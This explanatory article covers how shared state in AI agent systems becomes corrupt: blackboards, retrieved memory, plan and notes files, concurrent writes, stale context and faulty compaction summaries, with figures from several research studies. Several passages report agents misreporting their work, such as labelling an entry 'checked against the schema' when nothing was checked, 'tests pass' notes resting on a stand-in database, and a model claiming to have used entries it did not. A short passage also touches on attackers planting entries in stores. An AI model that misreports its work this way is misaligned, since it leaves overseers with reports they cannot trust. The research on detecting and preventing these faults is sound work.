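# Corrupted shared state in agent systems: wrong entries in blackboards, shared memory and working files

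## What is shared state, and what counts as corruption?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and feeds the results into the next prompt. The model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever a later call needs must be kept outside the model, in a file, a database or a running log, and put back into the prompt. Shared state is anything outside a single model call that later calls or other agents read and rely on. The place that holds it is a store, and one unit in the store (a note, a memory record, a line of a plan) is an entry. Groups of agents coordinate through stores. A single agent also depends on a store when it works from its own notes, as does a consumer assistant with a memory of its user. An entry is corrupt, whether or not an attacker caused it, when it is malformed, false, out of date, or marked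 as more certain than its source allows.

Suppose four agents are adding a sales report to an online shop. The first, a planner, writes in a plan file that the `orders` table identifies the buyer by a column called `customer_id`. The column is actually called `buyer_ref`, but the planner filled in the usual name without opening the database schema (the list of tables and columns). Three coding agents then read the plan. One writes the query that totals sales per buyer, another writes the web page that displays the totals, and the third writes the tests. The tests need a small stand-in database, which the third agent builds from the plan with a `customer_id` column, so the tests pass. The agent adds "sales query done, tests pass" to the progress notes, and the error first shows up when somebody runs the report on the real database.

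By then, correcting the line in the plan fixes very little, because the wrong name is also in the query, the page and the test database, and the notes contain a line that looks like independent evidence for it.

### The cycle of writing and reading

The example follows a cycle that recurs in every system with a store. An agent writes an entry to the store. A later call reads the entry, usually as plain text among other text in a prompt. The agent acts on what it read and writes a new entry based partly on the old one. The next reader starts from that new entry.

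A stored error is more serious than an error in a single message, which reaches one recipient who has the rest of the conversation and can question the sender. The stored error reaches every later reader, including agents that did not exist when the planner wrote it, without its history. The planner's prompt would have shown that no schema had been opened, but that prompt was gone once the planner finished, and only the column name remained. The error also reappears in new entries that depend on it. The tests did pass, but the note recording this was useful as evidence only if the wrong line was correct. An agent that compares the plan, code and test results will find that they agree, and cannot easily see that they agree because of one guess.

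The line between messages and shared state is not sharp. If a system keeps its whole conversation and gives it to every agent, its messages are shared state. The properties that make a stored error harmful also make a store useful. If the planner had opened the schema, three other agents would not have needed to.

### Where agents keep it

Four sorts of store come up repeatedly, and they expose readers to a wrong entry in different ways.

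A message pool is a common log where agents post messages and pick up those that concern them. In a blackboard system, agents communicate only by reading and posting entries in a common workspace. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) contrasts its blackboard with MetaGPT, an earlier framework that gives language-model agents the roles of a software company. MetaGPT's shared pool assists the agents by storing knowledge, whereas the blackboard carries all communication, and a wrong entry there is visible to every agent.

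Retrieved memory differs because a search step returns only the few records that best match the current query, from a store that may hold thousands of short records. A wrong record can go unused for weeks and then be retrieved without the newer record that contradicts it, because the newer record's wording matched the query less well.

Working files are the simplest kind of shared state. They include plans, progress notes, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read when they start work in a code repository. Agents usually edit these files in place, so a new value overwrites the old one and the file no longer shows that the two disagreed. Instruction files phrase their entries as directions, so agents have less reason to consider that the entries might be wrong.

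### The blackboard before language models

The blackboard is about fifty years old, and its first designers worried a good deal about wrong entries. It goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system built at Carnegie Mellon University, which evolved between 1971 and 1976 according to *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. Erman and Lesser set out the design in detail in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (1975). Han and Zhang instead credit its introduction to Barbara Hayes-Roth's *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (1985), but that paper addresses the narrower problem of which possible action an AI system should perform next, and it separates such control problems from the problems of the domain.

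Hearsay-II tried to recognize the words in spoken questions about a collection of computer-science abstracts. It divided the work among independent programs called knowledge sources, none of which had information about which others existed. One proposed syllables from segments of sound, another proposed words from syllables, and so on up to phrases. Erman and Lesser, writing in 1975, assumed from the start that every knowledge source would make mistakes. Its theory might be wrong, it might implement the theory badly, or it might be working from wrong data supplied by another knowledge source. The third cause is corrupted shared state. To limit the effects of an error, they applied other knowledge sources as soon as possible after it occurred.

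For that to work, an entry had to carry more than its content. Entries on the Hearsay-II blackboard were hypotheses, and every hypothesis had the same set of fields. Some fields held separate numerical ratings for prior information, evidence from the levels above and evidence from the levels below. Another summarized these ratings as a status of "unrated", "neutral", "verified", "guaranteed" or "rejected". Links joined lower hypotheses to the upper ones they supported. Each link had a strength, which could be negative where one hypothesis counted against another, and a type, such as AND if the upper hypothesis needed all of its supports or OR if the supports were alternatives.

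Erman, Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, use an ambiguous phrase to show what the links were for. A listener is unsure whether a speaker said "till" or "tell", and whether a later word was "rings" or "brings", which allows four phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". The blackboard could hold all the competing words and phrases at once. If new evidence counted against "till", the links led from that word to the phrases that used it. Erman and Lesser point out that all uses of a hypothesis share new information about it immediately, and that the explicit record of dependencies permits selective backtracking after an error. In the finished system, a module called RPOL gave every hypothesis a credibility rating from 0 to 100. It ran at high priority after any action that created or changed a hypothesis, and it used information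 that the other knowledge sources had attached.

Erman and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were fallible, because calculating a hypothesis's credibility means judging the knowledge that went into it, and that judgement is itself uncertain. A hypothesis also gained credibility by fitting with its neighbours, so a cluster of errors could in principle raise one another's ratings. The recording kept this in check because every interpretation had to fit the same sound wave, and the system interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. The database schema could have provided a similar check for the agents in the sales-report example, but nothing in their setup made them consult it.

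### What language-model blackboards kept

Han and Zhang's LbMAS is, by their account, the first blackboard system made of language-model agents. It follows the older blackboard design. A control unit, itself a language model, reads the board and selects agents for the next round. Each selected agent receives the entire board as its prompt and posts its output back. This repeats for up to four rounds or until a "decider" agent declares a solution. In the loop Han and Zhang describe, the board is updated after each agent, so a wrong message can reach the next agent within the same round. They also removed the separate memory that such agents commonly have, since the board already holds everything. This saves tokens (the units of text used to measure model usage), but it leaves each agent without its own record to check the board against.

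LbMAS omits most of the fields and links. Each entry is a message in ordinary prose, and the published design gives it no credibility number, no status, and no link to the messages it rests on, information that later systems record as provenance. LbMAS instead has agents with special duties. The critic points out errors in messages, including the models' own fabrications, and makes the agents responsible think again. The conflict-resolver looks for contradictions and names the agents involved, who may discuss the matter in a private part of the board before each posts a new message. The cleaner deletes useless or redundant messages.

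RPOL ran after every change, whereas the critic runs only in rounds when the control unit selects it, and its output is just another message. The conflict-resolver can act only when it finds a contradiction, and there was none in the sales-report case because all three coding agents had taken the column name from the same line. The cleaner can remove a message, but no link then leads to the later messages that drew on it.

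Han and Zhang tested one of these choices. When the cleaner marked redundant messages and left them on the board, accuracy fell from 85.17 to 84.38 percent on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), from 54.04 to 53.53 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and from 72.60 to 71.00 on MATH (competition problems). Accuracy fell on all three, but only by nine questions of 1,140, one of 198 and eight of 500. The models were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers vary from run to run, so chance could account for much of the difference. The test also concerned redundant messages, and its accuracy figures are only indirect evidence of how many false messages the critic catches. Raising the limit on rounds from four to eight gives the critic more opportunities to catch them, but it lowered the scores on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond and raised the one on MATH.

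Agreement among agents is also weak evidence that an answer is correct if they have all read the same board, because their judgments are not independent. The agents all agreed on 89.8 percent of the MMLU questions, 52.5 percent of GPQA-Diamond and 29.4 percent of MATH.

Some later designs have brought part of the structure back. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for programming contests whose blackboard has separate areas for the model of the problem, hypotheses about strategy, tests and counterexamples, and repair notes. The system runs candidate programs against tests, scores them, and writes the diagnostics back to the board. Wei and colleagues built it partly because they thought an early poor choice of strategy could dominate later steps in existing blackboard systems. Like the sound wave in Hearsay-II, test results provide evidence that does not come from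 another agent's opinion. The protection is only partial, because the evaluation step takes as input the model of the problem that ARIADNE builds at the start. If that model misstates a constraint, the evaluation may inherit the mistake, much as the stand-in database inherited `customer_id`.

### Four kinds of corruption

A malformed entry doesn't follow the format its readers require. For example, suppose the planner also writes a task list in JSON, a text format for structured data, and the field for a task's prerequisite contains "after the query" where the scheduling program needs a task number. The program may stop with an error or, worse, treat the field as empty and start the tasks in the wrong order. Some blackboards now run a schema check that rejects such entries. Mechanical tests work better on this kind of corruption than on any other.

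A false entry is well formed but has the wrong content. For example, `customer_id` is a valid column name, and only comparing it with the database shows that this column has a different name.

An entry is out of date when it was true at the time of writing but has since become false. If the planner had correctly written the column name `buyer_ref` on Monday and another agent had renamed the column on Tuesday, the plan would now be wrong even though no one had written anything false. This kind of error needs its own name because no check at the time of writing could have caught it.

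The remaining kind of corruption is in an entry's label. If the planner adds "checked against the schema" when it has checked nothing, the entry is corrupt even if the column name is right. The equivalent in Hearsay-II would be a hypothesis with the status "verified" that no knowledge source had tested. Such a label can do more damage than an error without one, because a reader who trusts the label has no reason to check the entry. The note "tests pass" is close to this kind of corruption. The tests did pass, but a reader will take the note to mean that the query works on the real database.

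Errors that an attacker plants are a separate problem. An attacker will choose an entry that passes the checks, and will try another if the first fails. A planner that guesses a column name wrong hasn't chosen its error to pass the checks. A check that stops most accidental errors may therefore stop hardly any planted ones, and a low success rate against attackers does not show that the check is useless against accidents. Researchers often insert wrong entries by hand to see what happens. These experiments are still relevant to accidental corruption if the inserted error is an ordinary mistake that wasn't tuned to get past the agents that read it.

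Whether a wrong entry gets into the store, whether a reader adopts it and whether its influence ends are separate questions. Entry depends on the writer and on any check made before the entry is stored. A reader adopts the entry by relying on it in an answer, an action or its next entry. If a plan file calls a column `customer_id` but the schema calls it `buyer_ref`, the agent writing the query could still open the schema, find the right name and ignore the plan. Whether the influence ends depends on what agents have built from the entry in the meantime. After someone corrects the plan file, the test database may still have the old column. A study may answer only one of these questions. An experimenter who types `customer_id` into a plan and counts the agents that use it measures adoption, but not how often planners write wrong names. An audit may find a hundred false records in a memory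 database that agents may never have retrieved.

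## How do ordinary faults put wrong entries into a shared store?

The planner in the sales-report example wrote a guess where its readers expected a finding, though every program worked as designed. A language model writes a plausible column name as fluently as a correct one, and the step that saves the text saves both in the same way. Errors that a model makes when summarizing its own notes enter the store the same way.

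Agents also record things about their own work that they have not established. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that holds shared text for groups of agents. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to list which of four shared entries it had used at each step. A second language model and a human annotator then reviewed the same 400 pairs of step and entry. The model judged that 32 percent of the claimed uses had not happened, while the human put the figure at 49 percent. The two rarely disagreed on pairs that both found clear, so borderline cases probably explain most of the gap. Even at the lower figure, a store that used these lists as its record of sources would name a wrong source about one time in three.

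### Writes that stop partway

An agent that adds a task to a JSON plan often rewrites the whole file. If the model reaches its output limit before the closing bracket, or the program crashes while saving, the file ends partway through the list. A strict parser then rejects the whole file, so the other agents lose the intact entries along with the broken one. Truncation is harder to notice in prose notes because the remaining text can still be a complete sentence. For example, "Delete the old table once the backup has finished" can be cut short to "Delete the old table".

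Programmers usually guard against crashes by writing the new version to a temporary file and then renaming it over the old one, so that readers find either the old version or the new one in full. S-Bus similarly replaces an entry's text and raises its version number under a single lock. Neither method helps if the text was already incomplete when it reached the store. S-Bus accepts any string as an entry's content, so it would save half a sentence unless a check on the content rejected it.

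A crash between two writes can leave files that are each well formed but inconsistent with each other. For example, an agent may mark a query as done in the plan and crash before it saves the query. A connection may also drop just after an agent sends a write, so that the agent cannot tell whether the write arrived. Whether it can safely resend depends on the kind of write. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates writes that set a value outright from writes whose effect builds on the existing value. A second copy of "set the budget to 70" changes nothing, but a second copy of "subtract 30" leaves a budget that started at 100 at 40 instead of 70.

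### Two agents write at once

Suppose a shared file lists a project's remaining budget as 100. Agent A has spent 30 and agent B has spent 20. Both read the file before either updates it. A subtracts 30 from 100 and writes 70. B then subtracts 20 from the same 100 and writes 80. The file now contains 80, although only 50 is left. If the writes happen in the other order, the file ends up with 70. Database engineers call this a lost update. Both agents did their arithmetic correctly, and 80 is a plausible balance, so a later reader has no reason to doubt it.

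A version check prevents this. The store keeps a version number for each entry and raises it with every write, and each agent must state which version it read when it writes. Here both agents read 100 at version 7. A writes 70, citing version 7, and the store saves it as version 8. B then tries to write 80, also citing version 7, and the store refuses because the entry is now at version 8. B must read the entry again and redo its subtraction, taking 20 from 70 and writing 50. If B only resent 80 with the new version number, the store would accept it and A's update would be lost. Engineers call this optimistic concurrency control because agents work without waiting for each other and deal with conflicts only when they occur.

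Agents must retry refused writes, and the number of retries grows with the number of agents. If four agents read the same version and one succeeds in each round, they need 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 attempts to make four writes. Twenty agents need 210 attempts for twenty writes. Khan measured a less regular pattern, in which agents kept writing to a single entry. The server refused 67.6 percent of attempts with four agents and 86.9 percent with sixteen. If each attempt fails independently with probability q, then K attempts all fail with probability q^K, and a 95 percent chance of success requires K to be at least log 0.05 / log q. That gives 8 attempts for four agents and 22 for sixteen. (Khan lists 28 for thirty-two agents, but the refusal rate there was 87.0 percent, for which the formula also gives 22.) S-Bus allows five attempts by default, which at the sixteen-agent rate succeed only about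 half the time. Khan suggests at least doubling the number of attempts when conflicts come in bursts.

A database can retry a write in milliseconds, but an agent may have to call its model again. Khan had four agents each make ten writes to one entry. A run took a median of 131 seconds with the version check and 38 seconds under last-write-wins, where each new write replaces the old one. The check preserved all 40 contributions, and last-write-wins preserved 10. Khan points out that these counts follow from the rules, since one write in four survives when four agents write together and the last one wins. The same applies to the paper's claim that 20 out of 20 trials ended in silent overwrites. Those trials also used last-write-wins with four simultaneous writers, so they don't measure how often deployed agents overwrite each other. The section that Khan cites for them describes a case study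 with no conflicts.

A simpler fix works for a budget. The agents can send "subtract 30" and "subtract 20" and let the store do the arithmetic, which gives 50 in either order. Repeated messages then become a problem again, so each message needs an identifier that lets the store recognize duplicates. Most of what agents write does not combine so easily. If one agent writes "use PostgreSQL" and another writes "use DynamoDB" (Khan's example), no merged entry can follow both.

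Retrying can make such an entry worse. Khan had four agents revise one shared text, using tasks from finance, healthcare and software design. Under last-write-wins, a judge model found contradictions in 77 of 90 final texts. With version checks and retries, it found them in all 90, because the checks preserved every agent's contribution, including an equity share of 65 percent and a later one of 60 percent. Khan has not checked the judge model's verdicts against human judgments, but this explanation for the increase is plausible. Khan recommends that agents take turns when they must all write to the same entry.

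### Values that change after an agent has read them

A lost update needs two agents writing to the same entry, but an agent that writes only to its own entry can still write something wrong if it relies on another entry that has changed since it read it. Khan describes agents repairing a bug in Django, a web framework. Two of them read version 3 of a shared schema, which describes a PostgreSQL database. A third agent then changes the schema to version 4, which describes a SQLite database. The first two finish a migration script and test data for PostgreSQL and save them in their own entries. A version check on those entries passes because no other agent has changed them.

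S-Bus deals with this by having its server log each entry an agent fetches over HTTP, along with the entry's version. When the agent later writes, the server takes a lock and compares the versions in that agent's log with the current ones. If any has changed, the server rejects the write and the agent has to read again. Otherwise it checks the version of the entry being written to, saves the text and releases the lock. The agents need no extra code, because the server builds the log from their ordinary HTTP requests.

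Khan tested this on four agents designing a data pipeline, each responsible for one part and reading all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 accepted writes rested on an out-of-date version of some other part. With it, none of 638 did, as the rule guarantees, but about 15 writes were refused in a run with 16 successful ones. The 92 percent rate without the check reflects the design of the test, in which every agent kept rewriting an entry that all the others had read, and Khan notes that the rate was much the same in all eight subject areas. Khan did not assess the quality of the designs, so the rate doesn't show that 590 of them were bad. In another test, on coding tasks where each agent again had its own entry, a judge model rated all 600 results coherent, including the half produced without the check. Either few of the changes mattered to the agents that had missed them, or the judge was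 too lenient to detect the problems they caused.

An ordinary database can enforce the same rule. When Khan ran a heavily contended workload on S-Bus, PostgreSQL and Redis (a fast store for simple values), the three systems refused 427,308 of 472,750 attempted writes and accepted no stale ones. S-Bus adds the automatic log of reads.

### What should a reader see?

A consistency model sets when, and in what order, one participant's writes become visible to the others. Suppose an agent saves a new schema and then posts "schema ready". Under a strict model, any agent that sees the note will also find the new schema. Under a looser model, the note may become visible first, and an agent that trusts it opens the old schema. Serializability, a strict rule from databases, requires concurrent work to produce the same result as if the participants had run one after another in some order. A final budget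 of 80 fails this test because running the updates in either order gives 50.

Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that agents' shared memory needs rules like those processor designers have worked out for hardware, and that nobody had formally defined such rules for agents. They distinguish between when a write becomes visible and what a reader should do when it finds conflicting versions. The second problem is harder for agents than for processors because entries such as plans and evidence can conflict in meaning even when they are stored in different places.

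A model's context makes the problem worse because when an agent reads a file, a copy of the text stays in the conversation. Lyu and colleagues write that if the file changes, the agent will treat the old value as current in every later call unless it reads the file again or something tells it about the change. Even when the store is now correct, the agent's next entry can put the error back.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation stale when it is still in the agent's context but no longer matches what a new read of the same source would return. In their example, an agent working on a shop's code reads that free shipping starts at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent says the order doesn't qualify.

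Liu and colleagues then built 40 question-answering tasks in which an agent reads a file containing an altered fact and the test restores the original right after. The agent can recover by reading the file again. When the old text was left alone, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 tasks correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. Telling the agents that the file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31, and forcing them to look at the exact changes before answering raised the scores to 36, 31 and 38. The researchers' system, Concord, links each piece of text in the context to its source and repairs or removes it when the source changes. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 correctly.

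These rates come from cases designed to go wrong, and the models may have succeeded without help in some of them because they had already learned the facts in training. Concord could also detect changes easily because it monitored the editing tool used to make them. The comparison between the methods is more informative than the rates. A warning that a file has changed leaves the old value in the context and relies on the agent to look up the new one.

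S-Bus has a similar weakness. In Khan's coding test, only 26.1 percent of the agents' references to shared entries were accompanied by a fetch in the same step, and the rest came from text already in the conversation. The server can still catch many of those, because its log keeps earlier reads for the rest of the session. But a new fetch updates the log without removing the old text from the model's context. Khan built a wrapper to expose this. It detected references to shared entries and fetched those entries again, but did not make the model rewrite its output. The final state was as corrupt as with no check.

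These faults can occur even when the agents work at different times. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the search step ranks it higher.

### Notifying agents instead of stopping them

Lyu and colleagues recorded a stale read on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose services Kubernetes starts and manages. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image (the packaged program that a service runs). Agent A had to find and repair them, and agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of them, `geo`, for a later release. A listed the services before the copy existed. B read `geo`'s bad image at 4.5 seconds and created the copy from it at 6.1 seconds. A repaired the three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the copy stayed on the bad image, ready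 to receive live traffic at the next release. A's final check listed the copy, but A judged it to be outside its task. The result would have been correct if either agent had finished before the other started. The agents wrote to different services throughout, so dividing the services between them would not have helped.

CoAgent, built by Lyu and colleagues, leaves both agents running and tells B what has changed. When A repaired `geo`, B received a message with the new value, decided that only the image setting in its copy depended on that value, and corrected the setting. The correction was complete 6.4 seconds after A's write. The table compares CoAgent with four other methods, on this case and on average over ten pairs of conflicting tasks.

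| Method | Average speed over ten pairs | Time on the `geo` case | `geo` copy correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1.00 | 50.2 s | yes |
| Both at once, no coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s | no |
| Locks held until the task ends | 1.04 | 53.1 s | yes |
| Check at the end, discard and retry | 0.93 | 63.7 s | yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | yes |

Locks were slow because agents read many entries when they start. Each agent had locked entries that the other needed to change, so both waited until the system cancelled B and made it start again. Discarding and retrying threw away about 32 seconds of B's work without showing B which part was wrong. Over the ten pairs, this method used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn, compared with 1.15 times for CoAgent.

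With notifications alone, agents can keep responding to each other's changes forever. Suppose x and y are both 8, and one agent is told to set x to half of y while the other is told to set y to half of x. Both write 4. Each is then notified of the other's change and halves its value again, which triggers another round. CoAgent therefore ranks the agents before they start and sends notifications only from earlier ranks to later ones. The first agent sets x to 4 and stops. The second is notified, changes y to 2 and also stops, which is the same result as running them in turn. If a write arrives out of rank order, the system can undo later-ranked writes and reapply them in the right order, using an undo step that each tool prepares beforehand. An agent must wait until every earlier-ranked agent has finished before it sends an email or makes a payment, because these have no undo step.

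Lyu and colleagues prove that the result matches a serial order, but they assume that a notified agent correctly works out which of its actions the change affects. The agent got this wrong in 5 of their 100 trials. They also assume that every action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and writes, but ordinary shell commands don't declare this. The ten pairs involved two agents each, and Lyu and colleagues constructed them to conflict, so the 13 percent success rate without coordination is weak evidence about agents whose tasks rarely overlap.

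### Locks and task files in coding teams

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, met several of these faults when it ran many coding agents at once. In its January 2026 account, agents of equal status coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it. Others failed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without taking the lock at all. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents did about as much work as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

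A lock that nobody releases is itself an out-of-date entry, since it shows work in progress that has stopped. A time limit would clear it, but a slow agent might outlast the limit and write after another agent had taken over, so the store would still need a version check. Some agents also changed the file without the lock, because it protected the file only if every agent remembered to take it. A store that refuses any write without a current version number doesn't rely on agents remembering. Cursor later tried optimistic concurrency control in place of the locks.

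Anthropic used narrower locks for a team of Claude agents that wrote a C compiler, according to its February 2026 account. Each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by creating a file for it in a folder called `current_tasks/`. In a simplified sequence from UT Austin course slides, the agent writes its name into the file, records the change in its own copy, pulls in the other agents' changes and pushes the result to the common repository. The lock relies on a version check by git, the version-control program. If two agents claim the same task, git accepts the first claim, and the second agent has to pick another task.

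These locks covered only tasks, so any agent could still edit any of the code. Anthropic says that merge conflicts were frequent but that Claude could resolve them. However, Git reports a conflict only when changes overlap in the text, and Lyu and colleagues point out that code that merges cleanly may still fail to compile. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git merges both changes. The next build would probably expose that error. Git will also merge contradictory statements in different parts of a notes file, but no build step checks those.

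## How does compaction write errors into an agent's own record?

An agent working alone can corrupt its own record even without a crash. Every action and result adds text to its context, which can hold only a limited amount. Compaction replaces most of that text with a summary. The agent then continues from the summary, so the summary is shared state even though only one agent uses it.

### How one summary becomes the source of the next

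Systems usually compact long before they reach the model's limit, because accuracy tends to fall as the context grows, even when the needed information is still in it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's advice to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. A long task may therefore go through several compactions.

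Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write the t-th compaction as

M_t = C(P, M_{t−1}, H_t, R_t)

C is the compressor, usually the same model as the agent. P is the fixed prompt, which includes the user's task. M_{t−1} is the previous summary (empty the first time), H_t is everything that has happened since then, and R_t is the latest action with its result. The agent continues from P, the new summary M_t, and R_t. It keeps the task and the latest step word for word, but keeps everything else only as far as M_t contains it.

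The next compaction has to start from the summary M_t because the original history H_t is no longer in the context. OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, puts the old summary at the top of the conversation and tells the model to "re-distill" it, pruning stale details instead of preserving it verbatim. After three compactions, an observation from early in the task has been rewritten three times, and the model had the original text only for the first rewrite.

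OpenClaw checks that each new summary has five required headings, keeps exact identifiers such as file names, and lists the user's task first among the pending requests. If two attempts fail, OpenClaw cancels the compaction and keeps the history. These checks cover only the summary's form, so a summary with a wrong decision under "Decisions" can still pass.

### Omission, distortion and inference

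A summary can mislead by omitting something the agent will need. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, a browsing agent was looking for a first name shared by two people. It had partly verified "Tom" and had not yet checked "Declan" or "Brian". The summary read "Awaiting verification: Declan and Brian". Tom was the right answer, and the agent never returned to it. Declan and Brian were indeed awaiting verification, but a reader will take the entry for the full list of candidates.

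Chen and colleagues use "commission" for a summary that adds or changes something without support in the history. One form is distortion. For example, a coding agent had to remove the calls to a function from `a.py` but leave those in `b.py`. After it finished with `a.py`, the summary changed the task to removing the function "from everywhere". The agent did so, and the tests failed. A single summary can also omit one fact and invent another. Another agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary replaced that name with "Jeffrey Hudson", and the agent searched for the wrong person.

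The compressor can also record its own inference as if it were settled. Min and Chen describe a user who asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log listed each habit with a yes or a no, so the agent should have changed the meditation line to "no". The summary instead recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. No tool had returned anything to support that decision. This is the mislabelled kind of corruption, like a plan that lists a column name as checked against the schema when nobody had checked it.

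### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Once a summary replaces the history, the agent's later behaviour can't reveal errors in the summary, because every later step starts from it. Chen and colleagues' system, Slipstream, avoids this problem by letting the agent continue with the full history while the compressor works. Before the summary is ready, the agent takes an average of 2.1 more steps on browsing tasks and 3.7 on coding tasks. Those steps and the summary come from the same history, but neither depends on the other, so the steps can reveal errors in the summary.

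A judge model then compares them, checking whether the summary still contains the facts that the new steps used and supports the plan that the agent was following. In the first example above, an agent with its full history would have gone on verifying Tom, and the judge could detect that Tom was missing from the summary. If the judge gives the summary at least seven out of ten, the agent switches to it and keeps the extra steps. Otherwise, the system repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis and the original text.

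Chen and colleagues tested this with two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real code repositories, and BrowseComp, where they search the web for facts that are hard to find. Omission accounted for roughly 90 percent of the compaction failures. On BrowseComp, 97 percent of the errors first appeared in the first step after compaction and the rest in the second. Errors took longer to appear on SWE-bench Verified because coding agents often reason for a while before they act on wrong information. There, 60 percent appeared in the first step, 88 percent by the third and 96 percent by the sixth.

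Slipstream raised the share of tasks solved by 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points on BrowseComp and by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with ordinary compaction. When Chen and colleagues ran the compressor in parallel without the judge, Qwen's coding accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the judge's checks. The judge rejected only 5.4 to 8.5 percent of coding summaries, but a run can include several summaries. If the judge rejects 7 percent of them, a run with four has about a 25 percent chance of at least one rejection.

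The check covers only what the agent uses in the next few steps, so a summary could drop a rule that matters at the very end of the task and still pass. The finding that most errors show early is only partly reassuring, because a mistake thirty steps later is much harder to trace to a particular summary. The judge also uses the agent's own continuation as its standard, so if the agent was already pursuing the wrong candidate, a summary that keeps it on that path will score well.

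### Plans that the compressor wrote itself

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from published agent systems and found that 21 instruct the compressor to provide decisions or next steps. The resulting summaries mix tool results with the compressor's suggestions for what to do next, and the agent cannot tell them apart afterwards.

To see how this affects task results, Min and Chen ran OpenClaw's compressor with GPT-5.6 Luna on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, with three runs per task. Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. The researchers excluded nine of these because they came from a faulty scenario, whose reference solution compares song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. Language models following a written protocol traced each of the other 35 failures to the action responsible, and the researchers settled any disagreements. In 29 of the 35, the action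 carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool outputs supported only four of those entries, contradicted three, and gave no support for the other 22.

In the most common pattern, which occurred in 15 runs, the summary reworded a user's instruction and changed its meaning. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message", and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones Leslie had not asked for.

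The 29 out of 35 figure overstates how much damage the summaries did. Nine of the failures came from a single scenario, and counting each pattern once per scenario gives 15 out of 19. An agent can also misread a task without a summary. On AppWorld's separate test tasks, the same model failed 15.9 percent of runs with its full history and 23.2 percent with OpenClaw's summaries, so the failure rate without compaction was about two thirds of the rate with it. In the habit-log case, one of the three runs succeeded despite having the same bad entry.

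### What a source judge removes

Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, deletes entries that have no source. It splits a new summary into entries and retrieves the tool output passages relevant to each one. Jev, a judge model that returns a probability instead of text, then estimates how likely each entry is to contain information from a tool output or the previous summary. The method deletes entries that score below 0.5 and keeps the rest exactly as the compressor wrote them. The shortened summary becomes the input to the next compaction.

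The filter has to run at every compaction because the compressor keeps writing new unsupported entries. Only 20.5 percent of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary still contained about four. By Jev's estimate, 67.7 percent of all to-dos had no source, compared with 3.4 percent of exact identifiers. The highest figure, 86.1 percent for pending user requests, overstates the problem. OpenClaw puts the user's task at the top of that list in every summary, and Min and Chen did not count the user's prompt as a source, so restatements of the task make up about half of those entries.

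The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Tasks and model | Full history | OpenClaw summaries | Summaries after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

Pruning helped in all four settings, although the smallest gain was two tasks out of 95. This is odd because entries with a source were barely more likely to be correct than entries without one (92.2 versus 90.6 percent in a sample of 298 decisions and to-dos). The filter must therefore delete many correct entries along with the few bad ones. Losing the correct entries probably does little harm because the user's instruction stays in the prompt, so an agent that loses a paraphrase of the instruction can read the original.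 In the habit-log case, the agent did that and succeeded in all three runs.

Deleting a correct note does harm when the agent can't recover the information from the original instruction. On one task, the filter removed a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked out the restriction again from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed two of its three runs. Min and Chen have not tested conversations in which the user gives instructions over several turns, where the summary may also replace earlier messages.

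Counting the previous summary as a source leaves another gap, because if the judge misses an unsupported entry once, the next summary can repeat it and the judge will find support for it in the previous summary.

### Why one study finds omissions and the other finds inventions

Chen and colleagues attribute nine in ten failures to missing information, while Min and Chen trace most of theirs to something the compressor wrote. Much of the difference comes from their methods. Slipstream compares a summary with what an agent does when it still has the full history, which is a good way to find what the summary lacks. Min and Chen asked which entry the failing action carried out. A missing fact has no entry, so any failure caused purely by omission could only have been among the six they classified as unrelated to the summary.

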